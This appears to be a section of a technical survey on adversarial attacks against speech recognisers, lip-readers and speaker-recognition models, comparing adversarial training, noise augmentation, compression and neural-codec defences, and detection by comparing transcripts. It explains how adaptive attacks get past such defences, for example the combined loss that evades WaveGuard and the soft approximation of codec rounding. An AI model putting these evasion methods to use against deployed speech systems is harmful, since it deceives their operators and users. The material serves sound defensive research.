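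Part of the gain may come from better recognition rather than greater robustness. Jia and colleagues' results table doesn't list the clean accuracy of the Mixup model with the same network, so higher clean accuracy can't be separated from a smaller loss under attack. The baseline had plenty of room to improve, since Feng and colleagues started from almost the same accuracy (83.7% on LRW and 38.2% on LRW-1000) and reached 88.4% and 55.7% with ordinary training refinements. A fair test of Mixup would report clean accuracy for both models and attack both with many-step PGD from several starting points, at stated budgets.

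### Lip-readers that transcribe sentences

No published study appears to have trained a sentence-level lip-reader, such as AV-HuBERT or Auto-AVSR, on multi-step adversarial perturbations. The nearest result is for a different task, deciding which visible person is speaking. *Push-Pull* (2022) found that adversarial training reduced the effect of attacks on models for that task.

*Improving Speaker-Independent Lipreading with Domain-Adversarial Training* (2017) uses a method that discourages a network from encoding who is speaking, so that it works better on new speakers. Despite the similar name, domain-adversarial training does not involve perturbed inputs.

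In principle, the min-max objective applies unchanged, with the CTC loss or the decoder's loss as $J$. Longer clips would require more computation, and a three-second GRID sentence has about 75 frames, compared with 29 for an LRW word. Encoder-decoder models add a difficulty because the decoder usually receives the correct earlier characters during training, but in use it receives its own output, where one wrong character can lead to more. An inner attack on the usual training loss would miss those later errors. An attack that feeds the decoder its own output would include them, but it would be slower and harder to differentiate.

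Developers of pretrained models would also have to decide whether to perturb the clips during pretraining, fine-tuning or both. Perturbing them only during fine-tuning takes much less compute, and Kinfu and Vidal did this with their video classifier.

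## Adversarial training for speech transcription

Adversarial training uses the same min-max objective for a speech recogniser as for a video classifier, but the inner attack is designed to corrupt a whole transcript instead of changing one label. In published tests, this training greatly reduces errors when the attack resembles the one used in training. Adversarially trained recognisers still have a word error rate above 50% when the attacker has their weights, and the training gives little protection against attacks that alter a learned representation of the speech rather than the waveform.

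### The loss and the budget for a transcript

For a CTC recogniser, the inner attack maximises the CTC loss, which depends on the total probability of all alignments of the correct text. The attack has to make all of these alignments unlikely, because any one of them can produce the correct words. For an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper, the attack maximises the decoder's loss, which sums one term per token of the correct text.

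The two kinds of model also fail differently. In *TransferBreaker*'s tests, CTC models under attack mostly replaced, dropped or broke up words, and the errors stayed close to the corrupted sound. Whisper's decoder builds on its own earlier output, so it could repeat itself endlessly or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording, which someone reading only the transcript can't recognize as an error. For example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching.

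Recordings also differ in loudness, so a fixed limit per sample can be faint noise in one clip and louder than the speech in another. *TransferBreaker* sets the limit for each clip from a signal-to-noise ratio of $s$ decibels:

$$\epsilon(\mathbf{x})=\sqrt{\frac{P(\mathbf{x})}{10^{s/10}}}$$

Here $P(\mathbf{x})$ is the clip's mean power, the average of its squared samples, and $\sqrt{P(\mathbf{x})}$ is its RMS amplitude. At 27 dB each sample may change by up to 4.5% of the RMS amplitude. The limit is 14% at 17 dB and 1.4% at 37 dB. If every sample changes by the full amount, the signal-to-noise ratio is exactly $s$, and any smaller change gives a higher ratio.

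Developers usually pad the shorter clips in a batch with silence. If they pad a three-second clip to twelve seconds and average the power over all twelve, the measured power falls to a quarter and the permitted change is halved. The model would then train on weaker attacks for short clips than for long ones.

### Training for noise and training for security

Researchers first trained speech recognisers on adversarial examples to make them more robust to ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) used an older type of recogniser that predicts a speech-sound label for every frame. A separate step had already aligned the labels with the frames, so the loss didn't have to sum over possible alignments. For each batch, they updated the model on the original features, computed an FGSM perturbation, and then updated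 the model again on the perturbed features with the same labels.

On Aurora-4, a test of newspaper text read aloud with added noise and different microphones, the average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. The drop was largest when recordings had both noise and a different microphone (from 18.11% to 14.75%). On clean recordings, the WER rose from 3.21% to 3.51%.

Sun and colleagues showed in a control experiment that the direction of the perturbation mattered. They used a model trained on clean speech to guide one trained on noisy copies, and the guided model had a word error rate (WER) of 9.70%. Adding FGSM perturbations lowered the WER to 8.50%, while adding random perturbations of the same size lowered it only to 9.48%. They did not attack the trained models, so these results only measure noise tolerance.

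Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, asked the opposite question, whether training on ordinary noise makes a recogniser harder to attack. They trained four architectures on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with and without added background noise, echo and speed changes. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted white-box attack on 300 clips per model, for up to 3,000 steps. In each table cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for noise-augmented training.

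| Recogniser | WER on noisy speech | Exact target produced | Level of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 5.4%, 5.1% | 100%, 100% | −35.4 dB, −35.4 dB |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 5,000 tokens | 19.5%, 11.5% | 88%, 74% | −27.2 dB, −23.9 dB |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder, 1,000 tokens | 21.1%, 14.4% | 98%, 96% | −42.0 dB, −37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9%, 18.9% | 100%, 100% | −56.3 dB, −54.9 dB |

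Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation improves adversarial robustness and should be routine. In their results, an attacker needed noise about 1.5 to 1.6 times as large in amplitude for the two recurrent models. But the attack still succeeded on at least 74% of clips, so I would say augmentation makes the attack modestly harder but is not a defence.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance variation between training runs. For wav2vec, changing only the speed of the training clips forced the attacker to use noise almost 6 dB louder. The full set of distortions includes the same speed changes but made no difference, which is hard to explain if the added variety protects the model.

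### A recogniser with both CTC and attention

Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020), in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, trained a speech recogniser on adversarial examples and tested it under attack. The recogniser has one encoder that feeds both a CTC output and an attention decoder, and it combines their scores.

Ordinary FGSM on the decoder adds up the loss over all tokens before taking the gradient. Kürzinger and colleagues suspected that this sum dilutes perturbations that strongly affect one part of the sentence. They instead computed a gradient for each short window $w$ of tokens, scaled all of these to the same size, and added them:

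$$\mathbf{g}=\sum_w\frac{\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}J_w}{\|\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}J_w\|_1}\qquad\qquad\boldsymbol{\delta}=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\mathbf{g})$$

Without the scaling, a window whose gradient is a hundred times larger than the others' would determine nearly every sign. An attack on a single window tended to change only nearby words. One such attack turned "any gave christina a present and it was beautiful" into "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful".

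The attack lowers the probability of the model's own transcript of the clean clip, not of the true transcript. This is meant to prevent label leaking, in which a model learns to work out the right answer from a predictable perturbation.

They trained for five ordinary epochs, then for five more in which each batch had a 5% chance of being joined by a perturbed copy. Some copies came from the attention attack alone and others from a mixture of it and a CTC attack. They tested on TED-LIUM v2, a collection of recorded talks. The table gives the WER when the recogniser combines its CTC and attention scores without a separate language model.

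| Model | Clean | White noise, 30 dB | White noise, 5 dB | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | 18.6% | 21.3% | 68.3% | 89.9% |
| Trained on attention attacks | 16.9% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 56.8% |
| Trained on mixed attacks | 16.5% | 18.7% | 65.8% | 58.6% |

With a language model, the baseline did even worse under attack, with a word error rate (WER) of 92.2%. The adversarially trained models had WERs between 56.8% and 65.0% across all decoding settings. Their lowest character error rates were 53.5% and 54.8%. These look better than the WERs mainly because WER counts a word with one wrong letter as entirely wrong.

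The adversarially trained models were also better on clean speech, which is unusual for adversarial training. Kürzinger and colleagues attribute a 1.8-point improvement over the baseline's best clean WER of 18.3% to this training. But the baseline was a published model with 50 million parameters, while the adversarially trained models had a different design with 14 million. Without a small model trained in the ordinary way, the comparison can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the design. The same problem affects the results under attack, though a drop of more than 30 points is harder to attribute to the design alone.

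The attack was weak by current standards. It took a single step and used the same method the models had trained on. It also changed the log-Mel features rather than the sound. Computing these features discards information, so the perturbed features can't be turned back exactly into audio that someone could upload.

### Attacks made on a public base model

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. *TransferBreaker* tested how much keeping the weights private protects them. It fine-tuned four public models (two versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B) on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacker saw only the public model and computed an untargeted perturbation on it, using 50 steps of PGD with momentum at 27 dB.

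These perturbations raised the average WER of the private models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Increasing the Polish fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the WER under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%.

Standard adversarial fine-tuning, which computes each training perturbation on the current version of the private model, lowered the average WER under attack to 42.8% but raised the WER on clean speech to 20.3%. The method proposed in *TransferBreaker* did better on both, with 27.8% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech.

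Its main idea is to compute training perturbations on the frozen public model, as the attacker would. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the private model's loss and $\mathbf{b}$ that of the public model's loss. For small perturbations, standard training and training on base-model perturbations minimise approximately

$$J+\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|\qquad\text{and}\qquad J+\epsilon\sum_i g_i\,\text{sign}(b_i)$$

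The second objective is easier to satisfy because terms of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a clip has only two samples, with $\mathbf{g}=(2,-2)$ and both entries of $\mathbf{b}$ positive. The base-model perturbation raises both samples by $\epsilon$, so the private model's loss doesn't change. An attacker who knows $\mathbf{g}$ would raise the first sample by $\epsilon$ and lower the second by $\epsilon$, which increases the loss by $4\epsilon$. Training only on base-model perturbations doesn't remove this weakness.

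The full method therefore replaces about half of these perturbations with mixed ones, computed from both models' gradients. The private model's share of the gradient rises from 5% at the first of ten attack steps to 50% at the last. A further term pulls the private encoder's output for the perturbed clip, $h_t(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})$, towards the public encoder's output for the clean clip, $h_b(\mathbf{x})$:

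$$L=J\big(f_t(\mathbf{x}),y\big)+4\,J\big(f_t(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),y\big)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\|h_t(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})-h_b(\mathbf{x})\big\|_2^2$$

where $f_t$ is the private model and $d$ is the number of values compared.

An adaptive attacker who knows this procedure can train a substitute for the private model on other public recordings, then compute perturbations on the substitute. The next table shows the WER averaged over three models in Polish and Portuguese.

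| Fine-tuning | Clean | Attack from the public model | Attack from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 91.4% | – |
| Standard adversarial | 17.2% | 37.6% | 45.0% |
| Base-model perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Base-model and mixed perturbations | 15.9% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| Full method | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

The advantage over standard adversarial training is large against attacks from the public model but only 1.9 points against the substitute. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller difference may not be reliable. A substitute trained on the private model's own data was stronger, with a WER of 45.2% to 53.4% across four combinations of model and language.

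When the attacker had the private weights, the advantage disappeared. Over the same four combinations, the full method averaged 57.8% and standard adversarial training 57.6%. Training on base-model perturbations alone did worse, at 65.6%. The full method therefore mainly suits organisations that can keep their weights secret, though it was also somewhat more accurate on clean speech than standard adversarial training.

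*TransferBreaker* compared the attack used for the main results with seven others at the same noise limit, and the strongest of them raised the WER by a further 1.4 to 3.6 points, depending on the model and language. The method also remained robust in a test on Polish at limits from 17 to 37 dB, but only against attacks from the public model. None of the attacks was targeted.

Preprocessing did much worse in the same setting. With a speech denoiser in front of an ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper-medium, attacks from the public model produced a WER of 64.2% in Polish and 62.5% in Portuguese, compared with 24.2% and 21.7% for the full method. A purifier based on a diffusion model (a generative model that removes noise in steps) lowered the WER under attack to 51.8% and 54.4%, but raised it on clean speech to 23.1% and 29.4%. The attacks weren't adapted to either preprocessing step, so these aren't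 worst-case results.

### Changes made in feature space

The budgets above limit the difference between two waveforms, but that difference is a poor measure of whether they sound alike. Reversing the sign of every sample barely changes how a recording sounds, yet the difference is twice as large as the original signal, a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 dB. Training on perturbations at 22 or 27 dB includes no changes that large, even ones that sound natural.

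Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, built an attack that doesn't limit the waveform difference. A frozen speech encoder $E$ turns the clip into features, the attack perturbs those features, and a frozen vocoder $V$, a network that generates sound from features, produces the new recording:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{adv}}=V\big(E(\mathbf{x})+\boldsymbol{\delta}\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2}{\|E(\mathbf{x})\|_2}\le0.1$$

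The attack raises the loss on the correct transcript and also penalises abrupt changes in the features and unusual high-frequency energy. When Liao and colleagues removed the part that attacks the recogniser, the WER was 6.6%, so the vocoder causes few of the errors.

Every attack was computed on the undefended, public Whisper-small, and the same files were then tested on defended versions. Four of these used different forms of adversarial training. The others added a preprocessing step or a vote before the model's final output: a low-pass filter, WaveGuard (which transforms the audio), AudioPure (a diffusion purifier) and PVP Vote. The table gives the WER in per cent on English audiobooks.

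| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Low-pass | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.7–5.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| PGD | 61.1 | 8.1–9.8 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 45.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7 | 16.2–17.0 | 39.2 | 32.3 | 27.3 | 76.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8 | 30.3–39.1 | 42.0 | 55.4 | 42.4 | 78.3 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 79.5 |
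| SlothSpeech | 39.5 | 8.7–9.4 | 14.9 | 15.0 | 8.7 | 28.5 |
| Feature space | 75.4 | 67.2–71.3 | 68.4 | 57.0 | 70.9 | 78.6 |

MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are multi-step versions of FGSM designed to transfer between models. Muting Whisper adds a short sound before the speech, and SlothSpeech was designed to slow the recogniser down.

Adversarial training cut the word error rate under PGD from 61% to below 10%, but under the feature-space attack only from 75% to about 70%. The pattern was similar in Mandarin, where the feature-space attack produced character error rates of 72.3% on the ordinary model and 65.5% to 66.6% on the adversarially trained ones. On English, VMI-FGSM did almost as well as the feature-space attack against two preprocessing defences, WaveGuard and PVP Vote, so those defences were weak against waveform noise too. AudioPure, another preprocessing defence, raised the character error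 rate on clean Mandarin from 6.3% to 27.7%.

Liao and colleagues couldn't give the attacks equal budgets because they change different things. Instead, they tuned each attack to cause the most errors on the public model while keeping three automatic speech-quality scores above 2.5. The feature-space recordings scored better than the VMI-FGSM ones. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the feature-space recordings indistinguishable from the clean clip when they heard both, and people transcribed these recordings with a WER of 5.5%. In a small test on 100 utterances, the recordings still caused errors after being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded by smartphone, with a WER of 78.2% compared with 7.5% for clean speech.

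The low figures for PGD are weak evidence that the trained models resist waveform noise. The attacker knew nothing about the defences, and VMI-FGSM, which also perturbs the waveform, caused about four times as many errors as PGD on the trained models. A white-box attack on those models would probably be even more effective, as it was on the adversarially fine-tuned models in *TransferBreaker*.

### Perturbations that the training left out

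Critics of adversarial training argue that it protects only against the perturbations used in training. The min-max objective penalises errors on the inputs that the inner attack finds, but doesn't constrain the model's output on other inputs. The feature-space results seem to be a clear case of this, since the trained models still made most of their earlier errors when the attack went outside the waveform budget.

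The argument is too strong if taken literally. Standard adversarial fine-tuning more than halved the WER caused by perturbations from the public model, even though it never used them. Some protection also carried over to ordinary distortion. When *TransferBreaker* compressed Polish speech with a telephone codec, its three defended models had WERs between 15.6% and 25.1%, compared with 17.8% to 29.1% for the ordinarily fine-tuned ones. The 2018 results on noisy speech also suggest this.

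The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that protection shrinks as the attack becomes less like the training perturbations. Against attacks from the public model, training on base-model perturbations alone gave a lower WER than standard adversarial training (23.0% compared with 37.6%), but against attacks from the substitute its WER was 12 points higher.

How strongly the feature-space results support even this version depends on why the attack worked. It may have succeeded because the training did not include that type of perturbation, or because its perturbations transfer unusually well between models. The attack did transfer well to undefended recognisers of a different design, with a WER of 39.8% on HuBERT, a CTC model. An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations by attacking one adversarially trained model directly, once through the waveform and once through the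 features. If both attacks produced a similar WER, the type of perturbation would matter less than it appears to from the table.

Defenders can train on a wider range of perturbations. Adding the mixed perturbations to the base-model ones reduced the WER under attacks from the substitute from 56.7% to 44.5%, and Lo and Patel improved a video classifier's combined robustness by training on more than one type of attack. Widening the range had a drawback in both cases. For the speech models, the WER under attacks from the public model rose from 23.0% to 26.6%, although the extra term on the encoder's output reversed most of that increase.

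Liao and colleagues didn't retrain any defence on feature-space examples, so it is unknown how well such retraining works against their attack. The computation looks feasible for a small model. Their attack took about ten seconds per utterance for 50 steps on one GPU, so one pass over 30,000 utterances would take about 83 hours, or 17 hours with ten steps. A harder problem is that the perturbations depend on the chosen encoder and vocoder. A defender who trains on one pair would still have to test the recogniser against others.

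## Compressing, quantising and filtering the input

Preprocessing defences change the clip, for example by compressing it, rounding its values or turning down some frequencies, and don't require retraining the recogniser. Most of the simpler ones take very little computing time. All of them assume that a perturbation depends on exact values, so that shifting those values stops it working but leaves the words recognisable. In published tests, this is often true of attacks that ignore the defence and only just succeed, but much less true of attacks that continue after the first success or take the transformation into account.

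### Are perturbations more fragile than speech?

The assumption about speech is easy to test with random noise. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compared random noise with PGD on 1,000 LibriSpeech clips. The base version of Whisper had a WER of 5.3% on clean clips. Random changes of up to 0.5% of each clip's peak raised it to 5.5%, while PGD at the same limit raised it to 76.8%. At 2% of the peak, the WER was 6.1% with random noise and 95.5% with PGD. The harm therefore comes almost entirely from the direction of the perturbation, so a small further change might be enough to disrupt the attack.

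The effect of transforming the input depends on how far the wrong answer outscores the others. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model that identifies which of ten people is speaking, using an attack that searches for the smallest L2 perturbation and has an adjustable confidence setting. At a setting of 0, the attack can stop as soon as a wrong speaker has the highest score. At 50, it continues until that speaker leads by a wide margin. The table gives accuracy in per cent for attacks that were not adapted to the transformations. The PGD column gives the lowest accuracy from six runs of 10 to 100 steps.

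| Transformation | Clean | Confidence 0 | Confidence 50 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quantisation | 86.8 | 86.8 | 49.9 | 55.4 |
| Median smoothing | 83.9 | 77.1 | 26.9 | 17.1 |
| Average smoothing | 98.1 | 96.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Resampling | 91.8 | 77.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Low-pass filter | 96.9 | 84.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Opus, constant bit rate | 88.6 | 84.0 | 31.5 | 14.1 |
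| MP3, constant bit rate | 96.4 | 87.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every transformation restores most of the accuracy lost to perturbations that barely succeed. But accuracy with average smoothing falls from 96.8% on these perturbations to zero on those that produce a wrong output with high confidence.

With average smoothing, accuracy was 47.5% under FAKEBOB, a black-box attack that stops once it has succeeded, and zero under PGD. Both attacks added about the same amount of noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 31 dB, so loudness doesn't explain the difference by itself.

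The transformations that protected best also lowered accuracy on clean speech the most. Variable-rate MP3, which adjusts its bit rate to preserve quality, lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points but gave no protection against PGD. Quantisation kept over half the accuracy under PGD but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points.

### What the transformations discard

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, tested five transformations of sound:

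- **Quantisation** to 6 bits leaves 64 levels, which are 1,024 units apart on the 16-bit scale. A change of 100 units usually disappears. So does very quiet speech, because samples within 512 units of a level at zero become zero.
- **Resampling** from 16,000 to 6,000 samples per second and back removes everything above 3,000 Hz, including much of the energy in sounds like "s" and "f".
- **Filtering** turns down the frequencies far above and far below the middle of the clip's spectrum by 30 dB, to about 3% of their amplitude.
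- **Mel inversion** reduces the sound to its energy in 80 frequency bands. This discards the phase, meaning the position of each wave within its cycle. An algorithm then estimates a new waveform that fits the band energies.
- **Linear predictive coding (LPC)** models each sample as a weighted sum of the previous 20 plus a source signal $e(n)$, which stands for the vocal cords:

$$x(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}a_k\,x(n-k)+e(n)$$

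The LPC version in this test keeps the weights $a_k$, which describe the shape of the vocal tract, and replaces $e(n)$ with random noise. Mel inversion and LPC both build a new waveform, while the other three methods stay fairly close to the original.

Average smoothing replaces each value with the mean of its neighbourhood. With a window of three, a perturbation that alternates between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ shrinks to a third of its size, but one that raises every value by $\epsilon$ is unchanged, so an attacker who knows about the smoothing can favour perturbations that vary slowly.

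JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the steps run from 10 to 121. If a perturbation changes every pixel by 4 and is spread evenly over the patterns, it changes each amount by 4. This is less than half the smallest step, so a pattern that was absent from the block rounds back to zero. But if an attacker brightens the whole block by 4, the amount of the uniform pattern rises by 32, which JPEG preserves exactly because the step for that pattern is 16. JPEG also usually stores colour at reduced resolution, but this is irrelevant to a lip-reading model that works in grey.

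MP3 applies a similar idea to sound. Andronic (2020) explains in *MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise* that the encoder splits the sound into frequency bands, estimates how much noise the speech would mask in each band, and tries to keep its rounding errors below that level. At low bit rates it also cuts off high frequencies and leaves gaps in the spectrum. Because MP3 discards what listeners can't hear, it should be well suited to removing perturbations that an attacker has hidden under the speech.

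A neural audio codec learns what to discard. An encoder network turns the sound into vectors, and a series of codebooks (lists of permitted vectors) rounds them. Each codebook rounds what the previous one left over:

$$q_k=\text{the entry of codebook }k\text{ nearest to }r_k,\qquad r_{k+1}=r_k-q_k$$

Here $r_1$ is the encoder's output. A decoder network turns the sum of the chosen entries back into sound.

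This invented example uses single numbers in place of vectors. The first codebook contains 0, 4 and 8, and the second contains −1, 0 and 1. The clean value 4.9 becomes 4 + 1 = 5, and the perturbed value 5.2 also becomes 5, which removes the perturbation. Adding a third codebook with −0.25, 0 and 0.25 leaves the clean value at 5 but changes the perturbed one to 5.25, which restores most of the perturbation. A codec with more codebooks reproduces speech more faithfully, but it can also preserve more of the attack.

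### MP3 in front of a speech recogniser

Andronic tested MP3 compression on a recogniser that combines CTC with an attention decoder, using short English sentences from the VoxForge collection. The attack was a single untargeted FGSM step on the recogniser's input features. To apply MP3, Andronic first had to convert the perturbed features back into sound, and this conversion alone weakened the attack.

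| Input | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Clean speech | 17.8% |
| Perturbed features | 70.5% |
| Sound rebuilt from those features | 62.2% |
| The same sound after MP3 at 24 kbit/s | 57.4% |

The thesis reports that the character error rate was 18.6% lower, in relative terms, on the compressed audio than on the perturbed features. Most of that reduction came from reconstructing the audio from the features. MP3 compression alone lowered the error rate by 4.8 points, or 7.7%, and the recogniser still got more than half the characters wrong. The attack was not designed to survive compression. MP3 increased errors on speech with ordinary background noise, which Andronic takes as evidence that compression removes adversarial noise specifically.

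Stronger compression can do more harm than the attack. Prescott and colleagues used MP3 at 8 kbit/s against PGD at 0.1% of the peak. This cut Whisper's WER from 38.5% to 19.6% but raised that of wav2vec 2.0, which had resisted the attack better, from 10.1% to 17.5%.

### Detecting attacks by comparing transcripts

WaveGuard, by Hussain and colleagues, uses transformations to detect attacks instead of removing them. It transcribes each recording twice, once as submitted and once after a transformation, and flags the recording if the character error rate between the transcripts exceeds a set threshold. The second transcript doesn't have to be correct. Most of the added time comes from the second transcription, since even the LPC transformation took only 0.8 seconds per clip on a processor that needed 2.5 seconds for one transcription.

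The detector was very accurate against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Its accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack was 98.5% to 100% with all five transformations. Its accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, against a universal perturbation, which is a single sound that disrupts any recording. That attack is untargeted, so its wrong transcript stays closer to the original and changes less when the perturbation fails.

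The adaptive attack had full knowledge of the system. With $g$ as the transformation and $z$ as the attacker's sentence, it minimised

$$J\big(f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),z\big)+J\big(f(g(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta})),z\big)$$

so that both transcripts would match the target. Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of resampling, mel inversion and LPC to get useful gradients, and always ran the real transformation in the forward direction. They tested 100 clips, on the DeepSpeech recogniser, and raised the noise limit until the detector did no better than guessing.

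| Transformation | Mean peak change that defeated it | Level relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None (recogniser alone) | 81 | −45.3 dB |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Resampling | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

Filtering gave almost no protection. Quantisation failed against changes about a fifth as large as the distance between its levels, because even a small change moves some samples across a rounding threshold. The attacked clips were more stable than genuine speech, so when the quantisation detector compared a random attacked clip with a random genuine one, it rated the attacked clip as more suspicious only 11% of the time.

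The attacker needed 27 to 30 times as much noise to get past mel inversion or LPC as to fool the recogniser alone, and listeners would clearly hear it. With the noise limited to 500 units, the detector was still 95.5% accurate with mel inversion and 86% accurate with LPC. This is good evidence that some transformations make a targeted attack much harder to hide.

Mel inversion isn't quite as good a defence as the table suggests, though. At the limit of 500, the attack on it produced the target sentence from the untransformed audio on only 34% of clips, although attacks on the same recogniser without a defence succeeded every time with much less noise. The attack had trouble with both of its objectives, which it weighted equally. An attack that weighted them differently, or achieved one before starting on the other, might need less noise.

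The adaptive test also covered only targeted attacks. An untargeted attacker, who wants any wrong transcript, has an easier task because the transcripts before and after the transformation only need to be wrong in similar ways. Hussain and colleagues argue that findings from images don't carry over to speech because the attacker has to control the output at every time step, both before and after the transformation. That argument doesn't apply to untargeted attackers, and their best success rate against WaveGuard hasn't been measured.

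When attacks are rare, a detector must have a very low false-alarm rate. If one recording in 1,000 is an attack and the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings, it raises about ten false alarms for every attack. Hussain and colleagues recommend mel inversion for public-facing systems because it caught the most adaptive attacks at very low false-alarm rates.

### Neural codecs and the choice of gradient

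Neural codecs do better than MP3 or Opus against an attack that doesn't take the codec into account. Prescott and colleagues compared three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) at about 4.5 kbit/s with Opus at the same rate and MP3 at its minimum of 8 kbit/s. They then ran an adaptive attack that computes gradients as if the codec returned its input unchanged, and averages over slightly noisy copies of the clip. The table gives the WER in per cent.

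| Defence | Whisper, PGD at 0.1% of peak | wav2vec 2.0, PGD at 0.1% | Whisper, adaptive at 0.5% | wav2vec 2.0, adaptive at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 10.1 | – | – |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 59.2 | 21.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| EnCodec | 10.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| DAC | 11.1 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Mimi | 8.9 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 5.2 |

The neural codecs' results against adaptive attacks are suspiciously good. For Whisper with EnCodec, an attacker who knew about the codec and had five times the noise budget caused fewer errors than one who didn't know about it (7.1% compared with 10.5%). The better-informed attacker could have used the weaker attack instead, so the adaptive attack must have been faulty. Prescott and colleagues reached the same conclusion because the attack's loss barely improved as it ran.

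Their remedy was to approximate the rounding itself. During the attack, a weighted average replaces the nearest codebook entry, and closer entries get more weight:

$$w_j=\frac{e^{-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_{l}e^{-\|r-e_l\|^2/\tau}}$$

where $e_j$ are the codebook's entries and $\tau$ controls how sharp the choice is. Take a codebook with the two entries 0 and 1 and a value of 0.4. Real rounding gives 0 and a gradient of zero. The weighted average is 0.45 at $\tau=1$ and 0.12 at $\tau=0.1$, and both rise if the attacker raises the value, so the gradient now points towards the threshold at 0.5. The attack lowers $\tau$ from about 1 to 0.1 as it runs, and the final test uses the real codec.

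This attack made much more progress and generally produced the highest WER of the three, especially with few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had looked best under ordinary PGD because it removed the perturbation without damaging the speech too much. That advantage largely disappeared under the new attack, and extra codebooks lowered the WER or made little difference in many combinations of codec and recogniser.

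The results cover untargeted attacks on two small recognisers. Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for $\tau$ throughout, and tuning it for each codec could make the attack stronger.

The approximation that failed here, which treats the transformation as if it did nothing, also failed in other studies. Hussain and colleagues found that it didn't work against mel inversion or LPC. Chen and colleagues found that it worked against quantisation and variable-rate compression but not against constant-rate compression, whose output doesn't line up with the input in time. Where the approximation failed, the transformation had changed the waveform too much for it to hold. A paper that tests a codec or resynthesis method only with this attack has probably overstated the protection.

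### The speaker-recognition results

Chen and colleagues tested 22 transformations for speaker recognition, and most became ineffective against adaptive attacks. They count constant-rate compression among the exceptions, because gradient approximation couldn't evade it. With MP3 and AAC (another common audio format), however, ordinary PGD had already reduced accuracy to 3% or less without any knowledge of the compression, so an adaptive attack could hardly lower it further. An adaptive version of FAKEBOB, which needs no gradients from the model, reduced accuracy with constant-rate AAC from 76.4% to 23.1%.

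Chen and colleagues' best defence, FeCo, works on the features computed from the sound. It groups frames with similar features and replaces each group with its average, which leaves fewer frames. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result varies between runs. The team used PGD-based adversarial training to train a network to recognise 251 speakers, with and without FeCo.

| Training | Clean | First adaptive PGD test | After tuning the attack |
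|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 95.7% | 53.8% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training with FeCo | 97.8% | 85.5% | 60.6% |

FeCo raised accuracy under attack by 13.6 percentage points once the attack was tuned, down from an apparent 32 points before tuning. The tuned attack took smaller steps and, against FeCo, averaged over 275 random draws per step instead of 50. (The tuned tests used 1,000 of the 2,887 test recordings, so the two gains aren't exactly comparable.) With FeCo, the tuned attack also needed 27,500 passes through the model (275 draws at each of 100 steps), compared with 100 without it. That is a real obstacle for an attacker who has to query a remote system, but much less of one for an attacker who has the weights and prepares one recording in advance.

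Adding a transformation to adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. In the first test, accuracy fell from 53.8% to about 44% with resampling or median smoothing and to 43.1% with average smoothing. The transformation may remove details the network needs without removing the perturbation.

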